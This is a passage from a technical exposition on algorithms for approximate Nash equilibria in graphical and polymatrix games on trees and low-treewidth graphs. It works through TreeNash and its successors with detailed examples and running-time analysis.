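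Random errors mostly cancel, whereas rounding errors can all have the same direction. Take a star with 1,000 leaves, each playing action 1 with probability 0.001, and a central player who receives 1 if at least one leaf plays action 1. The centre's expected payoff is 0.63. Rounding the leaves' probabilities to the nearest multiple of 1/50 changes it to 0. If we instead draw 50 actions from each leaf's strategy and use their frequencies as its new strategy, about 50 of the 50,000 draws are action 1, with a typical error of 7. The centre's expected payoff then typically changes by only about 0.05. This error would be much the same with a million leaves that each played action 1 with probability one in a million.

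The same cancellation keeps d out of Babichenko and Peretz's bound for ordinary equilibria, so allowing exceptions removes only the remaining log n.

The constants are again large. With two actions and ε = η = 0.1, players need more than about 2,360 neighbours before the weak bound gives a coarser grid than rounding. All players also count equally in the definition, so the exceptions may include the centre of a star, whose choice affects every leaf.

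The search takes polynomial time only when measured against the size of a full payoff table. A graphical game has a much shorter description, but the number of profiles on its grid still grows exponentially with the number of players.

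## How is the grid searched when the players form a tree?

With two actions per player, a grid of resolution s has (s+1)^n profiles, so testing them one by one soon becomes impractical. For 20 players in a row and s = 5, there are about 3.7 × 10^15 profiles. When the graph of the game is a tree, the TreeNash algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium on the same grid with far less computation, needing only 3,960 small checks in this example. Kearns and colleagues published the algorithm and the grid together in 2001. TreeNash's running time grows linearly with the number of players but exponentially with the number of neighbours each player has. A version without a grid finds exact equilibria, but it can take exponential time even when no player has many neighbours.

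### Solving one branch at a time

A tree is a connected graph without cycles, so removing any inner player splits it into separate branches. Once we fix that player's mixed strategy, the strategies played in one branch don't affect the payoffs in another. TreeNash therefore solves each branch separately, once for every grid strategy of the player it is attached to, and then combines the results.

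1. Choose any player as the root. Every other player has one neighbour on the way to the root, and any remaining neighbours are further out. A player with no neighbours further out is a leaf. Kearns and colleagues call the neighbours further out "parents" and the one nearer the root the "child", which reverses the usual convention for trees.
2. For each leaf U, whose neighbour is V, fill in a table with a row for each grid strategy v of V and a column for each grid strategy u of U. Enter 1 if u is within ε of a best response to v, and 0 otherwise.
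3. Work inwards. For an inner player V whose next player towards the root is W, fill in a table for the pairs (w, v). Enter 1 if V's outer neighbours have grid strategies that meet two conditions: each outer neighbour's own table has a 1 for its strategy paired with v, and v is within ε of a best response to w and all these strategies together. Store every combination that works, called a witness.
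4. At the root, do the same without a next player, which gives a single row.
5. Go back outwards. Pick any root strategy marked 1 and one of its witnesses, which assigns a strategy to each of the root's neighbours. Each of them then picks a witness for its own strategy and the root's, and so on out to the leaves.

A 1 at (w, v) means that when W plays w and V plays v, V and everyone further out can play within ε of a best response. The profile assembled in the second pass is therefore an ε-equilibrium. Conversely, any ε-equilibrium on the grid produces a 1 in every table, so the search succeeds whenever the grid contains one. The rounding theorem guarantees that it does for a large enough s. The players could run the algorithm themselves, because each of them exchanges tables and strategies only with neighbours.

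### Three players in a row

Ann, Ben and Cass each go to the café or the park. Ann and Cass do not affect each other's payoffs, so the graph is a chain with Ben in the middle.

- Ann receives 1 if she is in the same place as Ben, and 0 otherwise.
- Ben receives 0.25 if he is in the same place as Ann, plus 0.75 if he is in the same place as Cass.
- Cass receives 0.3 at the park. At the café she receives 1 if Ben is absent and 0 if he is there.

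Let a, b and c be their probabilities of going to the café. Take s = 5 and ε = 0.1, with Cass as the root and Ann as the leaf.

Ann earns b at the café and 1−b at the park. If b = 0.6, the café is better by 0.2, so her regret is 0.2(1−a). This is at most 0.1 when a is at least 0.5. Repeating this calculation for every b gives her table.

| | a = 0 | a = 0.2 | a = 0.4 | a = 0.6 | a = 0.8 | a = 1 |
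|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b = 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b = 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b = 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| b = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For Ben, the café is better than the park by

D = (a + 3c − 2)/2.

Ben's regret is (1−b)·D if D is positive and b·|D| otherwise. When c = 0.4 and b = 0.6, Ann's table allows a = 0.6, 0.8 or 1, for which D is −0.1, 0 or 0.1 and Ben's regret is 0.06, 0 or 0.04, respectively. All three are witnesses. In Ben's table below, each cell lists the witnesses, and a dash stands for an entry of 0.

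| | b = 0 | b = 0.2 | b = 0.4 | b = 0.6 | b = 0.8 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| c = 0.2 | 0 | – | – | – | – | – |
| c = 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |
| c = 0.8 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |
| c = 1 | – | – | – | – | – | 1 |

Cass earns 1−b at the café and 0.3 at the park. If c = 0, Ben's table allows only b = 0. Cass could then gain 0.7 by switching to the café, so her entry for c = 0 is 0. Her full table is a single row, shown here with its witnesses.

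| | c = 0 | c = 0.2 | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 | c = 0.8 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Witnesses for b | – | – | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.8 | – | – |

In the second pass, we pick c = 0.4 and its witness b = 0.8. Ben's table then gives a = 1. Computing the payoffs from scratch confirms the result.

| Player | Probability of café | Café earns | Park earns | Player earns | Regret |
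|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.02 |
| Cass | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

The profile is a 0.04-equilibrium. Following every possible choice of witnesses produces six profiles, which are the only 0.1-equilibria among the 216 on the grid. The game's only exact equilibrium, a = 1, b = 0.7 and c = 1/3, is not on the grid.

The search did better here than the 0.2-equilibrium that the rounding theorem for polymatrix games guarantees at s = 5. Kearns and colleagues also did better than their theorem guarantees when they illustrated TreeNash on a tree of eight players, with probabilities in steps of 0.01 and ε = 0.05. That grid is too coarse for their theorem to apply, whatever the number of neighbours, but the tables still contained many approximate equilibria.

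### The running time

TreeNash saves no work in a game this small, because Ben's table alone requires checking 6³ = 216 combinations of a, b and c, as many as there are profiles. It saves work when there are more players, because each extra player in the row adds 216 checks but multiplies the number of profiles by six. In a row of 20, the 18 inner players need 216 checks each and the two end players need 36 each, for a total of 3,960.

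In general, let g be the number of grid points per player, which is s+1 for two actions. A player with d neighbours requires a check of every combination of d+1 strategies, so the whole tree needs at most

n·g^(d+1)

checks. Each check computes expected payoffs from a table of up to m^(d+1) numbers. If d and m are fixed, s only has to grow like 1/ε, and the running time is polynomial in both n and 1/ε. TreeNash is then an FPTAS.

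The number of combinations to check grows quickly when some players have many neighbours. On the original grid of 2001, s grows roughly like 2^d, and raising that to the power d+1 gives 2^(O(d²)) combinations per player. On Ortiz's coarser grid, s grows like d/ε, so for fixed ε there are d^(O(d)) combinations per player. With two actions per player, d = 10 and ε = 0.1, setting s = d/ε = 100 reduces the number of combinations per player from about 10^71 to about 10^22.

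These running times should be compared with the size N of the input. A player with d neighbours and two actions has a payoff table of 2^(d+1) numbers, so d is less than log₂ N, and 2^(O(d)) steps is polynomial in N. A running time of d^d, or 2^(d·log₂ d), eventually exceeds any fixed power of 2^d, but it is at most N^(log₂ log₂ N), whose exponent grows extremely slowly. With the coarser grid, TreeNash is therefore a QPTAS when d is unbounded. By the usual definition it was already a QPTAS with the finer grid, since 2^(O(d²)) is at most N^(O(log N)), although Ortiz credits the coarser grid with making it one. The coarser grid does greatly reduce the exponent.

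Two earlier derivations raise the number of grid points to a power proportional to d, so their running time is polynomial in n, 1/ε and 2^d only when d is bounded. Kearns and colleagues stated the polynomial bound without this restriction. Kearns (2007), in *Graphical Games*, repeated it for a grid spacing of order ε/d and acknowledged that the original grid was much finer than necessary. Removing the exponential dependence on d requires a different way of filling in the tables.

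The number of actions also matters, because for fixed m the number of grid points grows like s^(m−1). Kearns and colleagues noted that the running time is exponential in m and said the same of the payoff tables, but for a fixed number of neighbours d the tables have only m^(d+1) entries, which is polynomial in m. TreeNash is therefore inefficient for games with many actions, and no other method is likely to be an FPTAS for them. *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations* (2016) points out that a two-player game is a tree, so the result that makes an FPTAS unlikely for two-player games applies here too.

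### Exact tables made of rectangles

TreeNash is well defined without a grid if the tables cover all probabilities from 0 to 1 and ε is zero. Such tables are hard to store, but Kearns and colleagues proved that, with two actions per player, the 1s in every table form a finite number of rectangles, some of which may be line segments or points. They called the resulting algorithm ExactTreeNash.

In the café game, Ann stays at the park if b is below 1/2, goes to the café if b is above 1/2, and may do anything if b is exactly 1/2. Her exact table therefore consists of three line segments. Ben mixes only when he is indifferent, which requires a + 3c = 2. Combining this with Ann's table gives five segments:

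- b = 0, with c from 0 to 2/3
- c = 2/3, with b from 0 to 1/2
- b = 1/2, with c from 2/3 back to 1/3
- c = 1/3, with b from 1/2 to 1
- b = 1, with c from 1/3 to 1

They join end to end to form a zigzag. Ben's grid table is a thickened version of this zigzag, so it includes every value of b for c = 0.4 and c = 0.6. Cass prefers the café if b is below 0.7 and the park if b is above 0.7. No point on the zigzag has Cass always choosing the preferred place, so b must be exactly 0.7, where Cass is indifferent. At b = 0.7, the zigzag gives c = 1/3 and Ann's table gives a = 1.

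The same steps work for any inner player V in a tree. V is willing to mix only when its two actions have equal payoffs. The difference between these payoffs is linear in each neighbour's probability when the others are fixed, so if each outer neighbour's probability ranges over one interval, the largest and smallest differences occur at the endpoints. From this, Kearns and colleagues deduced that the strategies of W for which V can be indifferent form at most two intervals.

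Each combination of one rectangle from every outer neighbour's table can therefore produce up to two new rectangles. Their bound on the total number of rectangles is 2^i·3^ℓ for a branch with i inner players and ℓ leaves. Ben's branch needs five rectangles, and its bound is six. For a binary tree of 31 players, 16 of them leaves, the bound at the root is about 1.4 × 10^12. A grid table for two actions has (s+1)² entries regardless of how many players are in the branch.

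### A faster exact algorithm that fails

Littman, Kearns and Singh, in *An Efficient, Exact Algorithm for Solving Tree-Structured Graphical Games*, tried to avoid this growth by giving up on finding all equilibria. For each strategy w of the next player, their algorithm keeps only one strategy v, not every possible one. The kept values of v form a step function of w with at most 2n steps, and they derived a running time of order n² log n + n²·2^d. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006), in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited*, showed that the algorithm is incorrect because its output is not always a Nash equilibrium.

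The algorithm fails even on the café game. In Ben's table, it starts at c = 0 and keeps b = 0 for as long as possible, up to c = 2/3. There it switches to b = 1, the option that extends furthest to the right. At the switch, it counts every b between 0 and 1 as acceptable to Ben, but at c = 2/3 the zigzag contains only b = 1 and the values from 0 to 1/2.

Cass is indifferent only at b = 0.7, so the algorithm picks c = 2/3 and b = 0.7, and then a = 1. With these choices, Ben earns 0.75 at the café and 0.25 at the park but goes to the park 30% of the time, so his regret is 0.15. The true equilibrium is at c = 1/3, on a part of the zigzag that the step function leaves out.

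*Path Polymatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2020) reports that Elkind and colleagues also found that the natural fix for the algorithm takes exponential time.

### Paths are easier than other trees

Elkind and colleagues proved that, on a path, an algorithm based on ExactTreeNash can store every rectangle and still compute all the equilibria of a two-action game in time quadratic in the number of players. The algorithm also runs in polynomial time on any graph in which each player has at most two neighbours, including cycles.

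The bound 2^i·3^ℓ does not show this, since even on a path it doubles with each inner player. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg, in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games*, instead count event points, the coordinates where rectangles begin or end. Each step along a path adds at most two event points. In the café game, the step from Ann's table to Ben's adds 1/3 and 2/3. The number of event points therefore grows only linearly along the path, and a table with few event points cannot contain many different rectangles.

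At a junction, combining intervals from different branches can multiply the number of rectangles. Elkind and colleagues proved that any two-pass algorithm of this type takes exponential time on some trees, even if they have bounded degree and a pathwidth of 2. (Pathwidth measures how far a graph is from being a path, which has pathwidth 1.) The result applies to methods that carry a description of all partial equilibria towards the root, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of another kind that finds a single equilibrium.

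Elkind and colleagues note that every two-action game on a tree of bounded degree has an equilibrium in which all the probabilities are rational, unlike some three-player games in which every player affects every other. An exact equilibrium on such a tree is therefore easy to write down. The probabilities are rational because the algorithm for trees solves only linear equations.

With more actions, exact computation is probably intractable on trees. Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding an exact equilibrium is PPAD-hard for polymatrix games on trees with 20 actions per player, and even on paths with 400. Earlier hardness proofs used one player for each gate of an arithmetic circuit, and the wiring between the gates created cycles in the graph. Deligkas and colleagues built a circuit with only a constant number of gates in each level, so one player can represent a whole level and the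 levels form a chain. Neither result covers trees with two actions per player.

The trees in their proof are caterpillars, paths with one extra player attached to each vertex, so nobody has more than three neighbours. TreeNash is an FPTAS for these games. This is consistent with the hardness of exact computation, because an exact equilibrium may need probabilities whose number of digits grows with the size of the game, and each further digit of accuracy makes s ten times larger. An FPTAS can still be impractical. With 20 actions and three neighbours, the number of combinations to check grows like the 76th power of 1/ε.

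## How can the search cope with players who have many neighbours?

TreeNash solves a tree branch by branch, but at each player it still checks every combination of the neighbours' grid strategies. The number of combinations is exponential in the number of neighbours d. A polymatrix game takes only about n·d·m² numbers to describe, so the search can take far longer than reading its description. For example, a star with a central player, 100 leaves and two actions per player has 200 payoff tables containing 800 numbers in total. A grid of resolution 10 is fine enough for ε = 0.1 in a polymatrix game, but it gives the 101 players 11^101, or about 10^105, combinations of strategies.

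In *Tractable Algorithms for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Generalized Graphical Games*, Ortiz and Irfan (2017) avoided this growth by rounding the expected payoffs as well as the strategies. For a fixed number of actions, their algorithm finds an ε-equilibrium of a polymatrix game on a tree in time polynomial in n, d and 1/ε.

### Keeping totals instead of combinations

A player in a polymatrix game only needs to know the total payoff that each of their own actions earns from the neighbours. Many combinations of the neighbours' strategies give the same totals, so the algorithm can add the neighbours one at a time and store the totals reached so far.

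Using exact totals would not reduce the computation enough. Choosing one number from each of d lists to reach a given total is a version of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard, and the number of different sums can double with every list. Rounding each number to a multiple of a fixed step keeps the number of possible sums small.

Like TreeNash, the algorithm works from the leaves to a root. For a player V whose next player towards the root is W, it fills in the table of pairs (w, v) as follows.

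1. Fix a grid strategy v for V, and start with a total of zero for each of V's m actions.
2. Take V's first outer neighbour. For every grid strategy that this neighbour's own table allows alongside v, compute what each of V's actions earns from it, round these m payoffs, and record them as a list of m totals.
3. Take the next outer neighbour and add each of its possible contributions to each recorded list. If several combinations lead to the same list, keep only one, with a note of the neighbour's strategy and the previous list that produced it.
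4. After the last outer neighbour, add W's rounded contribution for each grid strategy w. If any of the resulting lists makes v close enough to a best response, enter 1 at (w, v).

A second pass starts at the root and follows the notes back outwards, which gives every player a strategy.

### The two grids

The full version of the paper, *FPTAS for Mixed-Strategy Nash Equilibria in Tree Graphical Games and Their Generalizations*, divides the permitted error ε into thirds. The strategy grid comes from Ortiz's theorem with ε/3 in place of ε, so its spacing is ε/(6m) when the ranges of each player's payoff tables add up to 1. With largest-remainder rounding, a spacing of 2ε/(3m) is enough. The payoff grid has spacing ε/(3d).

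Rounding an exact equilibrium to the strategy grid produces regrets of at most ε/3. Rounding the payoffs changes each neighbour's contribution by at most half a step, or ε/(6d), so it changes an action's total by at most ε/6. Regret is the difference between two payoffs, so its error is at most ε/3. The rounded equilibrium therefore has an apparent regret of at most 2ε/3, and step 4 should accept any strategy within this limit. A profile that passes has a true regret of at most 2ε/3 + ε/3 = ε.

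The conference version uses quarters instead of thirds. Its test allows an apparent regret of ε/2 and the payoff error is at most ε/4, so it guarantees a 3ε/4-equilibrium and makes both grids finer than necessary. In both versions, the dynamic program as printed allows an apparent regret of ε, although the theorem before it sets a smaller maximum. With the full version's grid spacings, allowing ε would guarantee only a 4ε/3-equilibrium.

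### A star of five players

Ortiz and Irfan illustrate the algorithm on a star in which a central player, 0, plays matching pennies with each of four leaves. They report a 0.1-equilibrium in which players 0 and 3 show heads with probability 0.5, player 1 shows heads with probability 0.75, and players 2 and 4 always show tails. They do not specify in the figure's caption which side the centre takes in each game. Suppose the centre wants to match players 1 and 2 and differ from players 3 and 4, and that each game is worth 1/4 to it, so its total payoff lies between 0 and 1. All the reported probabilities are multiples of 1/4, so s = 4 is enough to reproduce the result.

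If the centre shows heads with probability 0.75, each leaf has a clear best response, which is also the worst one for the centre. Players 1 and 2 show tails and players 3 and 4 show heads, so the centre earns 0 from heads and 1 from tails, and its regret is 0.75. The centre's regret is also too large at probabilities 0, 0.25 and 1, which leaves only 0.5. At 0.5 every leaf is indifferent, so each leaf's table allows all five grid strategies.

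There are 5⁴ = 625 ways to combine the leaves' strategies. But each leaf adds 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 sixteenths to the centre's payoff from heads, so there are only 5 possible totals after one leaf, 9 after two, 13 after three and 17 after four. The search doesn't need to record the payoff from tails separately here because the two payoffs add up to 1. Computing the 17 totals takes 5 + 25 + 45 + 65 = 140 additions.

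The centre's regret is the distance between its payoff from heads and 1/2. It is at most 0.1 for three of the 17 totals: 7/16, 8/16 and 9/16. The reported profile has a total of 9/16.

| Leaf | Probability of heads | Adds to the centre's payoff from heads | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2/16 | 5/16 |
| 4 | 0 | 4/16 | 9/16 |

Heads earns the centre 9/16 and tails earns 7/16. The centre plays each half the time and earns 1/2, so its regret is 1/16, or 0.0625, and the leaves' regrets are zero. The profile is therefore a 0.1-equilibrium, one of 245 among the 3,125 profiles on this grid.

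The reported profile is a 0.1-equilibrium only if the centre plays opposite roles against players 2 and 4, so that their contributions cancel. If the centre instead wants to match all four leaves, playing heads earns it only 5/16 against the same strategies, and its regret is 3/16, which exceeds 0.1.

All payoffs in this example are multiples of 1/16, so the algorithm did not need to round. A hundred leaves of this kind would have 401 possible totals, compared with about 8 × 10^69 combinations.

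### The running time

Let g be the number of grid strategies per player. The payoff grid has about 3d/ε + 1 values between 0 and 1, so the number of possible lists is at most that number to the power m. Adding one neighbour means combining every strategy of the player with every strategy of the neighbour and every list, which takes about

g²·(3d/ε + 1)^m

steps. A tree has n − 1 edges, and g is itself at most a power of m/ε with an exponent of order m. The total is therefore n·(md/ε)^(O(m)). If m is fixed, this is polynomial in n, d and 1/ε, so the algorithm is an FPTAS. If m grows like a power of log n, it is a QPTAS.

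The exponent contains m because the algorithm stores a total for each action. Regret depends only on the differences between the actions' payoffs, so the algorithm could store m − 1 differences instead, or a single number when there are two actions. The table compares the work needed for one player with two actions when ε = 0.1, using the coarsest grids that guarantee success.

| Neighbours d | All combinations | Lists of two totals | Differences only |
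|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14,641 | 24 million | 260,000 |
| 8 | 2.4 billion | 450 million | 1.9 million |
| 20 | 7 × 10^21 | 7 billion | 12 million |
| 100 | 10^105 | 870 billion | 290 million |

TreeNash is still better for players with few neighbours, because the new algorithm needs a finer strategy grid to leave room for the payoff error. Ortiz and Irfan close with the 100-leaf star as an example of what the method makes possible.

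### Payoffs outside the usual range

The payoff grid must cover every running total that can occur, and these totals can fall outside the range 0 to 1 even when a player's overall payoff is scaled to that range. For example, if one neighbour's table contributes 21 and two others contribute −10 each, the overall payoff is 1, but the running total can reach 21. In the full version, Ortiz and Irfan therefore use a payoff grid with a wider range, and the number of payoff values grows like d²/ε instead of d/ε.

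They also give an example showing that this is unavoidable. In one instance, player 1 has two actions and three neighbours. In each table below, the rows are player 1's actions and the columns are one neighbour's actions.

| | Neighbour 2 | Neighbours 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 21, 20.9 | −10, −10.1 |
| Action 2 | −19.9, −20 | 10.1, 10 |

Player 1's total payoff always lies between 0 and 1. Ortiz and Irfan state that in such games no affine transformation can bring the individual entries into the same range while preserving the equilibrium conditions exactly. This is true if each table is transformed as a whole, but the rows can be shifted separately. Subtracting a constant from one row of a table and adding it to the same row of another leaves the total for that action unchanged, whatever the neighbours do. In the example, this can make all three tables identical, with entries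 of 1/3 and 0.233 for action 1, and 0.1 and 0 for action 2.

The same method works in every polymatrix game once we shift each action's rows so that they all have the same minimum. These equal minima add up to the action's lowest possible total, which is at least 0, so none of them is negative. Every running total then stays between 0 and 1, and about 3d/ε payoff values are always enough.

### Full payoff tables

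In a graphical game with full payoff tables, the neighbours' contributions don't add up, but the algorithm can still treat the neighbours one at a time. Averaging a player's table over one neighbour's mixed strategy gives a smaller table that no longer includes that neighbour. Ortiz and Irfan propose rounding every entry of the smaller table and then moving on to the next neighbour. They state a running time of

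n·(m(d+1)/ε)^(3m+2)·O(m^(2(d+1))).

The payoff table already has m^(d+1) entries, so for fixed m this would be an FPTAS for tree graphical games whose players have any number of neighbours, whereas TreeNash is only a QPTAS for these games.

The stated running time appears to be too low, because the algorithm has to store the whole remaining table after processing each neighbour. With two actions and ten neighbours, averaging over five of them leaves a table of 2⁶ = 64 numbers. If each number can take K rounded values, there are K^64 possible tables, but the published analysis counts about 64·K. Storing each entry separately would not be enough, because all the entries depend on the same strategies. For example, if a neighbour plays heads with probability q, one entry might be q and another 1 − q, so either could equal 1 but not both.

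The algorithm could record only the tables that occur, but there may be as many as g⁵ of them after five neighbours, the exponential growth the algorithm was supposed to avoid. The polymatrix algorithm doesn't have this problem, because its lists contain m numbers at every stage. The published analysis therefore supports an FPTAS for polymatrix trees, but not for games with full tables in which players can have any number of neighbours.

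Ortiz and Irfan also treat payoffs that add up over larger groups. They write the search as a constraint satisfaction problem whose variables are probabilities and running totals, with each constraint involving only a few variables. They then apply standard algorithms whose running time depends on how tree-like the constraints are. They state in one corollary that this gives an FPTAS when the problem's treewidth grows like log n and the other parameters are fixed. However, the time bound contains (1/ε)^(O(log n)) = n^(O(log(1/ε))), which is polynomial in n only for fixed ε, so the result is a PTAS rather than an FPTAS.

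### Defending a network

Chan and Ortiz (2015), in *Computing Nash Equilibrium in Interdependent Defense Games*, had already used a similar idea for games about protecting a network. Each of n sites has two actions, and an attacker has n + 1, since it can attack any one site or none. This means that m is not fixed, and the game is not a tree once we include the attacker. Chan and Ortiz nevertheless gave an FPTAS for when the sites form a directed tree with a single source. For arbitrary networks, they gave a heuristic that, in their experiments on Internet games, was faster and more accurate than a method in which players gradually adjust their strategies towards best responses.

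### Sampling the neighbours' choices

Storing a total for every action is impractical when m is large. In *Approximating Nash Equilibria in Tree Polymatrix Games*, Barman, Ligett and Piliouras (2015) showed how to choose the neighbours' strategies without storing totals. Their candidates are the k-uniform strategies, with k of order log(mn/ε)/ε², as in the sampling bound of Babichenko and colleagues. The algorithm fills in the same kind of tables as TreeNash and handles each player according to its number of outer neighbours.

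If a player has few outer neighbours, the algorithm tries all combinations. If there are many, it relaxes the problem by letting each outer neighbour use any weighted average of the strategies that its table allows. It then uses a linear program to look for averages that make the player's strategy an ε/2-best response. Such an average may not be an allowed strategy. For example, a neighbour's table might allow heads with probability 0 or 1 but nothing in between, while the linear program gives each a weight of 1/2, which means playing heads with probability 1/2.

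The algorithm then picks one allowed strategy at random for each neighbour, using the weights as probabilities. With 10,000 such neighbours, about half will get each strategy, typically to within a percentage point. By McDiarmid's inequality, the total payoff for each of the player's m actions changes by more than ε/4 with probability at most 2/m³. All m totals therefore stay within ε/4 of their original values with probability at least 1 − 2/m², and the algorithm needs at most two attempts on average. Because it checks each result, the answer is always correct and only the running time is random.

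This argument requires every neighbour to have a small influence. Barman and colleagues assume that each payoff from a neighbour is at most the larger of 1/d and ε/(2√(6d ln m)), and that each player's total payoff lies between 0 and 1. Ben's payoffs in the café example violate this assumption because he has two neighbours and receives 0.75 for being in the same place as one of them, Cass. Moving constants between rows cannot fix this, because his payoff from Cass varies by 0.75 even when his own action is fixed. Barman and colleagues left open whether there is a quasi-polynomial algorithm that does not need the assumption.

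The expected running time is

m^(O(log m·log(mn/ε)/ε⁴)).

One factor of 1/ε² in the exponent comes from the length of the k-uniform lists, and the other comes from players with too few neighbours for sampling to work. When payoffs are at most 1/d, the proof requires d to be at least 24 ln m/ε², which is 1,664 for two actions and ε = 0.1. Below that number the algorithm tries all combinations, so it would not help with the star with 100 leaves. With many actions, however, its running time is quasi-polynomial in m, while the payoff grid's is exponential in m.

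### Graphs that are nearly trees

Deligkas and colleagues extended the method of rounded payoffs to polymatrix games whose graphs have cycles but a small treewidth. Treewidth is measured by arranging overlapping groups of players, called bags, in a tree. Every two neighbours must share a bag, and the bags that contain any given player must be connected in the tree. The treewidth w is one less than the size of the largest bag in an arrangement that makes that bag as small as possible. A cycle of five players has treewidth 2, with bags {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 4, 5}.

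For each bag, the algorithm records candidates, each consisting of a k-uniform strategy for every player in the bag and the approximate payoff that each of these players' actions earns from players the algorithm has already dropped. In the cycle, it drops player 2 when it moves from {1, 2, 3} to {1, 3, 4}. Both of player 2's neighbours are in the first bag, so the algorithm can check player 2's regret there. It then adds player 2's contribution to the recorded payoffs of players 1 and 3, rounds those payoffs, and discards player 2's strategy. Where two branches meet, it combines candidates that assign the same strategies and adds their payoffs.

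The recorded payoffs are multiples of ε/(2n). Each player left behind adds a rounding error of at most ε/(4n), so the total error stays below ε/4. Testing for a regret of ε then guarantees a 1.5ε-equilibrium, and the search succeeds whenever the candidates include an ε/4-equilibrium. Deligkas and colleagues ensure this by setting k = 128(ln m + ln n + ln(8/ε))/ε². The running time is

O(n·m^(2kw)·(n/ε)^(2mw)).

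(The theorem in the main text prints a plus sign between the last two factors, but the analysis in the appendix gives the product.)

Deligkas and colleagues describe the algorithm as a QPTAS for up to ln n actions per player. For fixed m and w it is a PTAS, because k grows only like log n and m^k is then a power of n. For a tree with two actions per player and ε = 0.1, that power is about n^17,700, and nearly all of it comes from using k-uniform strategies. By the rounding theorem for polymatrix games, a grid of resolution 2m/ε also contains an ε/4-equilibrium, and in this example the grid has 41 strategies per player for any n. If this grid replaced the k-uniform strategies and the rows were shifted as above, the same algorithm would be an FPTAS for fixed m and w. They chose this design mainly because it can also handle extra conditions on the equilibrium, such as a high total payoff.

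| Algorithm | Assumptions | Running time | Actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TreeNash | Tree | n·g^(d+1) checks | FPTAS for fixed m and d |
| Ortiz and Irfan | Tree, payoffs on a common scale | n·(md/ε)^(O(m)) | FPTAS for fixed m, QPTAS for m up to a power of log n |
| Barman and colleagues | Tree, small payoff from each neighbour | m^(O(log m·log(mn/ε)/ε⁴)), expected | QPTAS for any m, PTAS for fixed m |
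| Deligkas and colleagues | Treewidth w, total payoffs from 0 to 1 | n·m^(2kw)·(n/ε)^(2mw) | QPTAS for m up to ln n and fixed w |

### What remains hard on trees

Games on trees probably have no FPTAS when the number of actions is unbounded, because two-player games are a special case and probably have none. When each player in the tree has a bounded number of neighbours, the algorithm of Barman and colleagues takes m^(O((log m + log n)/ε²)) time. For two players, this matches the running time of the sampling search of Lipton and colleagues.

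The approximation is also essential, because finding exact equilibria is PPAD-hard on trees with 20 actions per player. Deligkas and colleagues prove this by using the players' probabilities to carry out arithmetic. The players along the main path alternate between storing numbers and checking them. Each player's 20 actions form ten pairs, and a storing player's probability of choosing the first action in a pair represents a number between 0 and 0.1.

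Each player on the path has a leaf attached to it. When both choose the same pair, the leaf gains a large amount and the player loses the same amount. In equilibrium, the player must therefore give each pair a total probability of exactly 0.1.

The checking player makes a stored number equal to some value f computed from the numbers of the previous storing player. One of its actions earns the stored number and another earns f. If the stored number is above f, the checking player prefers the first action, which gives the storing player a reason to lower the number. If the stored number is below f, the incentives are reversed. In equilibrium, the stored number therefore equals f, or the nearer of 0 and 0.1 if f lies outside that range. To turn these trees into paths, Deligkas and colleagues merge each leaf into a player on the path next to the one it was attached to. The merged player chooses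 an action for both roles at once, so the number of actions rises to 20² = 400.

An approximate equilibrium doesn't have to solve the underlying problem, because the circuit magnifies errors. It extracts the binary digits of a number by repeatedly removing the leading digit and doubling what is left. An initial error grows about 1,000-fold after ten digits and about 10^30-fold after 100. A polynomially small ε cannot prevent this. Deligkas and colleagues leave open the exact problem for trees with two actions per player and for paths with only slightly more than two actions per player. They also ask for a simpler FPTAS than the one by Ortiz and Irfan.

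On graphs with many cycles, even a rough approximation can be hard to compute. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a 0.191-equilibrium of any polymatrix game with two actions per player. It also cites a proof that finding an ε-equilibrium of such games is PPAD-hard for every fixed ε below 2√73 − 17, or about 0.088. Ortiz and Irfan report that Aviad Rubinstein proved the problem PPAD-complete for some constant ε even when no player has more than three neighbours.

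## What happens when the graph has cycles?

TreeNash depends on splitting the graph into separate branches, which is impossible around a cycle. A search can still handle the players one at a time, but it has to keep track of more strategies at once, and its running time grows exponentially with the number it tracks. When that number is too large, a heuristic called NashProp can be used instead, which passes TreeNash's tables around the cycles. NashProp can take exponential time, but it was fast on almost all the test games.

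### The game as a constraint satisfaction problem

A constraint satisfaction problem has variables, a finite list of values for each variable, and constraints that each allow only some combinations of values for a few variables. In map colouring, for example, the variables are countries, the values are colours, and each border is a constraint. *Multi-Agent Algorithms for Solving Graphical Games* (Vickrey and Koller, 2002) puts the discretised game in this form. Each player is a variable and the grid strategies are its values. Each player also has one constraint, which allows a combination of strategies for the player and its neighbours if the player's regret is at most ε. The solutions are exactly the ε-equilibria on the grid.

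A solution is also a pure approximate equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) of the larger game whose actions are the grid points. Methods for finding pure equilibria therefore apply to the grid, provided they allow a regret of up to ε. The larger game has the same graph as the original, and Soni, Singh and Wellman (2007) call it the ε-induced game in *Constraint Satisfaction Algorithms for Graphical Games*.

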